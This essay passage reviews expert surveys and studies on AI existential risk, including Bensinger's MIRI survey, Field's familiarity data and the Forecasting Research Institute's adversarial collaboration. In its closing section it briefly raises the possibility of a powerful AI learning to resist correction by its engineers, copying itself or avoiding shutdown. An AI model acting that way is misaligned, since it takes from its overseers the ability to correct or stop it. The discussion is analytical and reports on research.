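If people who build AI are the wrong experts, a pollster could instead ask people who study its risks, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked professionally on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who gave their type of employer, only 4 per cent worked for a company building the most advanced systems.

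Such a panel knows the arguments, but someone who thinks the danger is nonsense is unlikely to spend a career studying it. Similarly, a poll of theologians would probably find that most believe in God, partly because believers are more likely to take up theology. The same is true to some extent of people who study epidemics, but epidemics keep happening, so researchers who exaggerate them will sooner or later look foolish, a check that specialists in human extinction don't face.

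In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons. Forty-four people (about 38 per cent) replied.

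| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

These figures are far higher than the median of 5 per cent that Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers at large, but the questions were different. One respondent pointed out that even a wonderful future would count if it were drastically worse than the best possible one. Bensinger warned readers not to draw strong conclusions, since people's opinions might have affected whether they replied.

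*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports a lower figure from another survey of specialists, sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, whatever its cause, was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent. That median is only twice the figure for ordinary AI researchers.

The specialists didn't agree with one another either. In Bensinger's survey, one person answered about 2 per cent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96 per cent. Bensinger had also overestimated his colleagues' concern. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems above one in ten. On the nearest equivalent question in 2021, 11 of 19 (58 per cent) did.

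### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worry

In Field's survey, people who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about risk. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The better people knew "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Assuming a linear relationship, familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

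Field suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from rejecting it. That is possible, but researchers who have read the literature could be more worried than those who haven't even if reading it changed nobody's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried before they read anything. Half of them then read the literature, as do a tenth of the other 80, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 18 readers, 10 (56 per cent) are worried, compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12 per cent).

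Field's sample could have produced some of the pattern in this way. About 9 per cent of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the subject. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. People who read the arguments and find them weak may also stop reading before they learn the vocabulary.

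An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was an excerpt from a piece by Russell on the value alignment problem, and another was a news article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Still, reading an excerpt for five minutes is a weak test of whether studying the subject changes people's opinions.

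The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a longer attempt. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

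The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and three of the six who lowered their estimates said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of the risk. Yampolskiy had written that an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. These sceptics studied it and remained unconvinced, although there were only 22 participants and only two of the sceptics were experts in the subject.

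Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. One sceptic said the group regarded a 1 per cent risk as high.

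*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a much larger study of public arguments, found a similar split. It used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and traced each conflict to its source. About 40 per cent of these root disagreements were over what causes what, and 26 per cent were over forecasts. Another 19 per cent were over present facts, half the share expected from the mix of claims in the arguments, and 11 per cent were over values.

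LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of AI researchers, and people may have reasons they don't give in interviews. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, shared knowledge of today's systems doesn't resolve most of the dispute.

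### What practitioners still know

Some of the remaining questions are still technical. Whether engineers can correct a powerful system after its release, or whether it would learn to resist them, depends partly on how such systems work, and the people who build and test them are well placed to find out. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would change their estimates if a test showed an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown. Designing such a test and recognising its flaws would take technical knowledge.

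Knowing the subject seems to have helped with forecasts too. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress on four measures, but the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent from the superforecasters.

Yampolskiy proposed giving the evidence to "impartial juries of non-peers", scientists from other fields with no stake in the answer. He also wanted developers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe, which would make most researchers' beliefs matter less. Both ideas have merit, but some AI researchers would still have to explain the evidence to the jury and check developers' proofs for regulators.

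Most people can't judge the risks of AI for themselves. As Fisher and Severini note, studies have repeatedly found that the public has a poor grasp of how AI works, and politicians are often no better placed. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for action on AI in June 2023, he relied on the fact that the loudest warnings came from the people who had designed it.

How far a layperson should follow AI researchers depends on which of the four claims is at issue. They are probably the best guides to whether human-level AI is possible and, despite their record, to whether it is near. They know part of what matters in judging the danger, and historians, economists and people who study accidents know other parts. Whether work on AI risk deserves priority over malaria or nuclear weapons also depends on how much harm those problems do and how much people today owe to future generations,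 and training in machine learning gives nobody special authority on those questions.
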